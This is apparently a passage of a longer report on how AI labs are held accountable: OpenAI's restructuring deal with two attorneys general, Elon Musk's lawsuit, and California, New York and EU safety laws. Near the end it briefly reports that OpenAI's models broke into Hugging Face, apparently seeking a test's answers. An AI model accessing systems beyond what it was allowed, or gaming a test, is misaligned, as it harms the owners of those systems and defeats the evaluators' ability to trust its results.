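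Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Evaluators can compare several labs and do not depend on any one of them for a salary, but they see only what the labs show them.

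Bengio's advice is more convincing for people in Coxon's old job than for people in Robinson's. A pretraining researcher who leaves takes some skill away from the race, and the public loses little oversight. But the person who supervises the safety reports is one of the few who would notice a launch going ahead on bad evidence, and the company can replace him with someone less inclined to object.

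But an employee who stays as a witness has to be able to speak. Hubinger and Marks were able to agree publicly with a colleague who had just quit Anthropic. If OpenAI's remaining safety researchers conclude from the October dismissals that they should keep quiet, they will still help build the models, but outsiders will learn nothing from them.

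## 2024 to October 2025: two attorneys general bargain over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI publicly announced its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not need a whistleblower to learn of it. OpenAI could not safely go ahead if either of them objected. By October 2025 they had used that leverage to obtain about twenty written commitments (the restructuring conditions).

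### What the investors wanted

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* says the money would turn into debt if OpenAI missed the deadline, which would have much the same effect.

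SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a tighter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, partly on behalf of co-investors. It would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) explains that the second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026. A company's waterfall is the order in which it distributes profits, and OpenAI's included the cap on investors' returns. So $20 billion depended on OpenAI replacing it with something closer to ordinary shares.

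OpenAI thought it would fall behind without the money. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure. They also pointed out that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the company's 2018 model.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the business.

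SoftBank's published terms concerned the division of profits and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) complained that OpenAI had never explained why simpler finances meant removing the nonprofit, and later events support the complaint. The final structure let the nonprofit keep choosing the company's directors. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) confirms that SoftBank still paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025.

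### Why two officials mattered

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either could have asked a court to stop the restructuring by arguing that the directors were abandoning the charity's purpose.

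Not For Private Gain cited Delaware case law under which a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest approved it. An investor who bought shares in the new company might therefore have faced a lawsuit years later to undo the restructuring. It was much safer to have both attorneys general promise beforehand not to object.

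Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the funding round. According to a spokesperson cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, the state seldom intervenes over a corporate charter, and when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital. Her office hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help its own lawyers. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his investigation had taken a year and a half.

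### The petitions and OpenAI's reply

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI and sue to protect its charitable assets. The petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit could no longer protect them. The coalition wanted him to block the restructuring, have the assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI.

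A week later Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates. They reminded Bonta and Jennings that the nonprofit's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argued that no sum of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

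They also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power over the company, because that power depended on the nonprofit's control. If the nonprofit became an ordinary shareholder, only shareholders could sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission.

OpenAI could reply that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival built AGI first. According to the letter, OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly because its nonprofit had to put humanity first, and the plan would remove that difference. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the nonprofit's duty had made OpenAI more careful. Yet according to the same letter, OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to reserve computing power for safety research while the nonprofit was in full control.

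On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in their letter to Bonta on 15 May, writing that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct by then, but the petitioners were describing the December plan, and Jennings's office later described that plan in much the same way.

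The lawyers had a better answer to the accusation that OpenAI had misused charitable assets. They said the nonprofit's main assets were its financial interests in the company. It had received some of these in 2019 in exchange for property, at a price based on an independent valuation, and nobody had since diverted them to private use. They added that charities may control businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. None of this showed that money could make up for the nonprofit losing control of the company, but OpenAI was no longer proposing that exchange.

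The dispute moved on to what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a second letter that the nonprofit currently managed the company, while a controlling shareholder can do little more than choose directors. If the nonprofit dismissed a PBC director for putting profit first, her replacement would have the same duty to balance profit with the mission and might make the same decision. OpenAI's lawyers described the duty similarly, but presented it as a way to be accountable to investors while remaining faithful to the mission.

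Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to have the company's charter put the mission above every other interest, and to give the nonprofit or some other body enough power to enforce that priority. The attorneys general secured the priority only for safety and security, and obtained only part of the enforcement power requested.

### Class N stock

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The memorandum has 28 clauses (California Department of Justice, 2025). An appendix by Not For Private Gain matches most of them to paragraphs in Delaware's statement.

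Under clause 2, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, controls the company through its Class N common stock. These shares work much like the Class T shares of Anthropic's Trust, except that they let the Foundation choose the whole board instead of a majority. The Foundation's control therefore does not depend on its 26% financial stake, and selling more ordinary shares to investors would not by itself reduce that control.

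Clause 7 protects the Class N stock by requiring the Foundation's written approval before the company can change its mission, merge, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its charter in ways that would particularly harm the Foundation's rights. With a few exceptions, the company also needs approval to create other shares that can vote on directors.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be difficult to win at present. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose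 the replacement. But the vote will become easier to win if the Foundation's stake shrinks, and the possibility of removal may already make directors more attentive to large investors.

Clause 2 also lets the Foundation's board give up the Foundation's Class N stock, which would end several of the other protections.

### The safety rule and the committee

Clause 8 puts the mission-only rule for safety and security into the company's charter. On these matters, directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest" besides the mission. On other subjects, a PBC's ordinary balancing duty applies. For example, directors may weigh profits when they set the price of ChatGPT, but not when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

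Many decisions fall between these two. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, could be seen as a safety issue or a business expense. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, so what the rule covers depends partly on what the SSC takes up.

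Under clauses 9 to 11, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. The company must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. In the invented case, the SSC could impose the three-month delay even if one failure in fifty was within the company's limits.

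The strongest power the memorandum spells out is the power to halt a release. It is less clear whether the SSC could also stop a training run or the internal use of a dangerous model. The approval right might be broad enough, since it also applies to development, but the details are in the contract and in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026. Bonta's office was entitled to the contract, so it may know the answer.

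The SSC also does not have to record its reasons. Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to write down its reasons whenever it made an important decision. Without such a record, an official who suspected the committee of approving a launch for commercial reasons would have to reconstruct its thinking from emails and memories.

### Directors who sit on both boards

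In October 2025 Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Clause 10 bars the SSC's chair from sitting on the company's board but allows the chair to attend its meetings. Clause 14 gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who was not on the company's board.

Two such directors can ask awkward questions, but they can't outvote a majority who serve on both boards. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both to take yearly training on their separate duties, taught by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. The training may help directors who are unsure which board they are serving, but it will do little for one who understands her duties and still doesn't want to overrule a decision she has just made on the other board.

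Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have relationships that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides who meets this standard.

Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, on request and free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this clause to get full-time investigators for the SSC, which needs them because its members are part-time directors.

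### What OpenAI has to report

The memorandum gives outsiders more information than charity law or PBC law would on its own.

| What OpenAI must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A report on the company's progress toward its mission | The public | At least once a year |
| A meeting with the Foundation directors on its Mission & Strategy Committee | Attorney general's office | Twice a year |
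| A meeting with senior company staff | Attorney general's office | Every quarter, or more often if needed |
| Notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in Class N rights | Attorney general's office | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| Notice of a material change to the SSC's authority | Attorney general's office | In advance, with no fixed period |

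OpenAI must include every material fact in the 21-day notice, and an incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for them, but the notice does not give the state a veto. An attorney general who disliked the proposal would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to change it or to find grounds for asking a court to stop it.

The public report adds to OpenAI's obligations, because a PBC otherwise has to report only to its shareholders. But OpenAI decides most of what goes into it. The memorandum does not require the report to mention safety incidents, disagreements between the SSC and the company, or launches the committee delayed.

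### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

The California memorandum looks like a contract. Both sides signed it, OpenAI made promises, and the attorney general agreed in return not to object to the restructuring. Under clause 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. OpenAI could argue that some clauses only describe its plans, since the memorandum calls the whole list "representations". That argument would be weak for a clause with a deadline, such as the one on the second director, but stronger for clause 12, under which OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers and others.

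Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, but many of the promises concern the company. So if the company failed to publish its report, Bonta would probably take action against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply.

The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, but a judge could order OpenAI to do what it promised. Damages for a breach such as a missing safety review would be hard to calculate. Clause 28 preserves all of the attorney general's other powers, so the office could still use charity law against the Foundation's directors if the breach showed that they had neglected the mission.

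Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had misled him, he could still object, but he would be asking a court to take apart a company in which outsiders had since invested billions. A judge would probably look for a milder remedy.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, subject to conditions. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that both attorneys general made their decisions depend on OpenAI keeping its commitments and reserved the right to go to court. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying afterwards that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

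The California memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone, so OpenAI cannot withdraw just because it changes its mind. But a successor to Bonta could agree with OpenAI in writing to cancel it, without a public hearing or a judge's approval, or could stop asking for meetings.

Members of the public probably can't enforce the memorandum, even though humanity is supposed to benefit from it. It gives nobody outside the agreement a right to sue, and clause 23 limits its terms to the parties. Someone who thought OpenAI had broken a promise could complain to the attorney general or apply to sue as a relator under his supervision. The safety rule is also in the company's charter, so a large shareholder might be able to sue over a breach, though she would be asking the court to stop the directors from considering her own profits.

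### What the public lost and gained

The outcome was a clear improvement on the December 2024 plan, but in most respects a retreat from the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. Critics tend to compare it with the 2019 structure.

They object first to the loss of the profit cap. In exchange, the Foundation received its 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The October valuation was about $500 billion, so if the company issued no new shares in the meantime, it would have to be worth about $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive them.

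Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If the company reaches a value of $1 trillion and the Foundation still owns 26%, the Foundation's shares will be worth $260 billion. Under the old rules it might have received much less, because many investors would not have reached their caps. But if AGI makes the company worth $50 trillion, the old rules might have given most of that to the nonprofit. OpenAI has not published the caps or the size of the warrant, so outsiders can't work out the valuation above which the old rules would have given the nonprofit more. Jennings had Moelis analyse the deal, and the California memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when the Foundation should sometimes prefer caution.

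Second, the nonprofit lost full control. It used to manage the whole business, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. The nonprofit now chooses the directors and can block decisions on safety, but the company may sell AGI much like any other product.

The overlap between the boards could weaken even the Foundation's remaining powers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* calls the boards virtually identical and describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. If so, their power to replace the company's directors does little to check the company, since they would be replacing themselves. That power would mainly protect them from outside shareholders. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to help block a takeover by Elon Musk.

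In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen went further, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. It urged the attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. If Public Citizen is right about how OpenAI was operating, the old structure protected the mission less than it seemed to, so the restructuring gave up less protection.

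Another criticism is that OpenAI's mission statement does not mention safety. Ebrahim, a scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks changes to the statement signal that profits now matter more to OpenAI than safety. Clause 8 of the memorandum partly addresses this concern because it deals with safety directly, but it doesn't help with decisions that the directors classify as ordinary business.

Defenders emphasise that the nonprofit survived. Senator Chris Coons praised the agreement for keeping it in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked seeing a public benefit corporation used in this way.

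The best argument for the bargain is that it turned vague duties into written ones. Before October 2025, an attorney general unhappy with OpenAI could rely only on the general duties of charity law, but the office can now also point to a missing report or a missed deadline. Not For Private Gain concedes that the attorneys general may end up supervising OpenAI more closely than before, because regular meetings oblige them to pay attention.

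But the promises that are easiest to enforce matter least. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has published a report. To prove that directors broke the safety rule, the state has to show what they were thinking when they approved a launch, which is nearly as hard as proving a breach of the old duties. Under the rule, though, directors can no longer defend themselves by saying that they struck a reasonable balance between safety and revenue.

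### Bargaining before a deal closes

The attorneys general could not have obtained most of this through ordinary supervision. Charity law does not entitle them to choose a safety committee's chair or demand quarterly meetings with a company's executives. If they had sued in 2023, they would have had to prove a breach and accept whatever remedy a judge thought proportionate, while OpenAI carried on as before.

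A pending transaction reverses much of this. Only OpenAI had to act by a certain date. The attorneys general could put pressure on it without winning a lawsuit, because even one they eventually lost might have run past SoftBank's deadline and put $20 billion at risk. OpenAI also had a reason to answer their questions, since their promise not to object would be worth little if it rested on incomplete information. In a negotiation, they could also ask for things that no court would order.

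Microsoft, which could also block changes to OpenAI's structure, was bargaining at the same time. The attorneys general could not take shares, so they asked for rules. Microsoft gave up some exclusive rights and received about 27% of the new company, along with a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

Like Pennsylvania's attorney general in the Hershey case, Bonta was looking after his state as well as the charity. The memorandum's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in California, and its first clause keeps both headquarters there. Bonta listed the headquarters clause among his achievements, alongside safety. Delaware's statement has no such clause. This doesn't prove that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in return, but each request in a negotiation makes the other side less willing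 to agree to others.

The states' leverage also had limits. If talks had failed and OpenAI had lost its funding, voters might have blamed the attorneys general for crippling a major employer. A court might also have ruled that the directors were entitled to restructure, which would have left the states with nothing.

The attorneys general lost most of their leverage when the deal closed. The requirement that OpenAI give them 21 days' notice of certain changes is an attempt to restore it, by warning them while OpenAI still wants something they can delay. The next such occasion may be a stock market listing, which Altman called "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But OpenAI may not have to give notice if it can list without changing who controls the company or weakening the Class N stock.

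## 2024 to 2026: Musk's suit and the limits of private claims

Elon Musk was suing OpenAI while the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with it in private. His case appears to be the first private suit over OpenAI's mission to reach a trial. He lost in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

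### A donor who became a rival

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* records that Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of it as office rent. In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for advanced AI. The others seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". That September he threatened to stop giving unless the others committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

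Musk sued in state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), the second complaint added antitrust, securities and racketeering claims to the original one about the charity. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some and postponed the competition claims to a second phase. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* notes that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman.

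The main claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that his gifts came with binding terms requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that the defendants had broken both. The other claim was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach.

OpenAI replied that a competitor was using the courts to slow it down, and xAI was one of the plaintiffs. In February 2025 Musk and several investors offered $97.5 billion for the charity's assets, and OpenAI asked the judge to consider the offer as evidence that he wanted the technology for himself, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI also countersued for unfair competition. At the trial, its lawyer told jurors that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after founding a rival (The Next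 Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

Even if OpenAI was right about Musk's motives, it could still have broken its promises to him. The judge had to decide whether the law let Musk sue over those promises.

### The refused injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit before the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes her as calling the request "extraordinary and rarely granted", since Musk was asking at the outset, on a thin record, for what he hoped to win at the end. He had only emails, with no contract or gift agreement, and at a hearing in February she had remarked that he had given a lot of money "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). She called his chances on the trust claim a "toss-up", which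 was not enough for an injunction.

But she took the claim seriously. She wrote that if the gifts had created a trust, the balance of harm to the two sides "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) read this as a strong hint that she would then block the plan. She offered to hold an early trial in the autumn on whether the gifts had created a trust. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), took her to mean that the plan might well have a serious flaw but she needed more evidence.

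OpenAI dropped that plan two months later, after talks with the attorneys general. The ruling probably gave the attorneys general more leverage, because prospective investors now knew that a federal judge might undo the conversion. Musk's bid, whatever his motive, may also have helped by giving officials a public price to compare with what the nonprofit would receive.

### Whether a donor may sue

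Musk had also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to let him sue as a relator, in the name of the people of the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) reported to the court that Bonta had refused in April 2025. The case therefore tested whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose after the attorney general has refused him relator status.

Musk could sue only as a donor. He could not sue as a director, because he had left the board six years earlier. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he had no standing to recover anything for it.

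In January 2026 she ruled that a donor who has created a charitable trust may enforce it. She relied on the 1964 case in which California's supreme court let trustees of an osteopathic college sue without the attorney general. She also relied on a 2005 decision in which a state appeal court let a donor sue after UCLA did not appoint a qualified surgeon to a professorship of heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed.

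OpenAI's best objection concerned the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law written by judges and scholars. The 1959 edition said that creating a charitable trust did not by itself entitle someone to enforce it. The 2012 edition says it does, and OpenAI argued that California's courts had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that those courts routinely follow the newer edition. She may be right, but other courts are free to disagree, and California's supreme court has final authority over the state's law.

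OpenAI also pointed out that most of the money had passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction at once and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to suggest where it goes. The judge ruled that Musk could still sue, because the funds had sent the money where he advised. Otherwise, she wrote, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

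OpenAI argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers held that it did, because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. Her reasoning would therefore also support a suit by someone other than a donor, such as a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation.

But not every gift creates a trust that the donor can enforce. A gift to a hospital creates one if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers left for trial whether Musk had attached his two terms, and the jury never reached that question.

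Even if Musk had won, the court would have enforced only his terms, not the whole mission. Neither term was about safety, and Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial. An order to make OpenAI's most capable models open source could have made the public less safe, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

### Who would have received the money

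In January 2026 Musk told the court that he wanted the nonprofit's wrongful gains, which OpenAI put at more than $100 billion, paid to himself. His expert calculated the nonprofit's share of the company's value, then the part of that share that he attributed to Musk's donations. Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of robbing the charity, but by OpenAI's figure he was asking for most of the charity's stake, which had been worth about $130 billion in October 2025.

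Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit, Altman to lose his board seat, and the court to unwind the October 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future products and deals. The new demands fitted his story better, but OpenAI replied that they amounted to suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. It also said that under California law, only a current director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a judge to remove a charity's director.

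OpenAI also had a fair point about timing. Musk had not tried to block the October deal, and he had not amended his complaint after it closed. His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not this one. By the trial, the deal would be six months old and many other companies would have made plans around it.

A donor can ask a court to make a charity honour the terms of a gift rather than return the money, as the UCLA donor did. Musk might have done better to ask for that from the beginning. It is still unclear how far a court could go in imposing such an order on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because he lost before any court had to rule on one.

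### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors advised the judge, who made the decision. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they unanimously found that both claims had come too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

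Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk sued in August 2024, so he had to show that he could not have discovered the breach before August 2021. The judge had earlier applied a two-year limit to the unjust enrichment claim. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the planned company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk wrote publicly in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

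Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone, so he only understood this in 2023, when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment. In January the judge had thought this plausible enough to put to a jury, but the jurors concluded that he had known enough to sue years earlier (Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026)).

Time limits make it hard to challenge guardians who abandon a mission gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little to show a judge beyond a press release about a company that promised to put the mission first. By the time the evidence was strong, the deadline to sue had passed. Attorneys general have more time, since California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a comparable case.

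The claim against Microsoft failed because there was no breach left for it to have assisted, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains. Jurors did not consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict also did not cover the competition claims or OpenAI's countersuit.

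Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle. The date he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No appeal court appears to have ruled by December 2026.

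### What the lawsuit made public

Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery in Musk's suit produced much of what outsiders know about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, also testified about releases his committee had delayed. No disclosure rule had required OpenAI to publish any of this.

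Discovery also turned up Greg Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). He had also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge thought a jury could read some of the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. The notes could also mean that Brockman was undecided, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit company until 2019.

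OpenAI had announced the cap on its first-round investors' profits in 2019, and the January ruling gives the caps for Microsoft. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion and $60 billion on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. These caps add up to $92 billion, the return Microsoft's board had seen in a projection. From 2025 the last cap would rise by 20% a year, doubling about every four years, which might have left very little for the nonprofit.

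An attorney general would have wanted to see a third item much earlier. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a restructuring, intended partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI announced a plan to do that in December 2024. If the attorneys general had known about the plans in 2022, they could have started asking questions more than two years before Delaware opened its review.

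This evidence is better than most of what whistleblowers and journalists can offer, because witnesses gave it under oath and the other side could challenge it. But the parties chose what to look for. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude documents about the attorneys general's review, telling her that it had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". She also let the parties keep some papers sealed. Most of the documents were years old, so outsiders can learn a good deal from them about 2017 but almost nothing about whether the models OpenAI was selling during the trial were safe.

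### Depending on the plaintiff

The public got these documents because Musk could afford to sue and his rivalry with OpenAI made him persistent. Few donors could pay for a case like this, and one without a grudge would probably have settled or given up, in which case the papers might have stayed private.

It also made him an unreliable guardian of the mission. He could drop any claim or settle on terms that suited xAI, and for months he sought a remedy that would have taken most of the charity's wealth. The attorney general could have stopped a relator from doing this, but nobody supervises a donor who sues in his own name.

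The suit was also slow. The judge ruled on the injunction within about four months, but the verdict came 21 months after Musk filed in federal court and nearly seven months after the restructuring closed. In the invented case, where the directors release a model over their safety staff's objections, a donor who sued on launch day could expect the model to be obsolete by the time of the verdict.

Future donors can avoid some of Musk's difficulties by writing down what a gift is for and who may enforce it. But the mission guardians of the largest labs do not depend on donors. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its shares in the company, and Anthropic's Trust has never needed gifts. The next private plaintiffs are more likely to be shareholders, who have their own money at stake.

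## 2025 and 2026: safety regulators and outside evaluators

Musk's lawsuit revealed almost nothing about the safety of OpenAI's current models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to publish some information about the safety of their models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators see information that no law required the companies to publish.

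### What the laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company decides most of what it promises, but then has to keep those promises. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It sends the same office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

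New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules. Developers must also disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

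The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, roughly those of large-scale harm, and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show they comply by other means.

| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
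| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with rules from the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states reduced their penalties to these figures. A California Legislature analysis records a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes cuts from $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, which California's attorney general can't do under SB 53.

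In the invented case, a California official would check whether the company's framework allowed the release and whether its published report was honest. If the framework counted the biology result as acceptable, the company would have complied. SB 53 gives the official no reason to find out whether the directors were thinking about the rival's launch, or why the guardians let them go ahead.

The reporting duty also has a large gap. Late amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, so a company that loses control of a model has to report it as a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED reports that the models were apparently looking for the answers to a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the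 incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. Even if OpenAI had been required to report it, the public might have learned little, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

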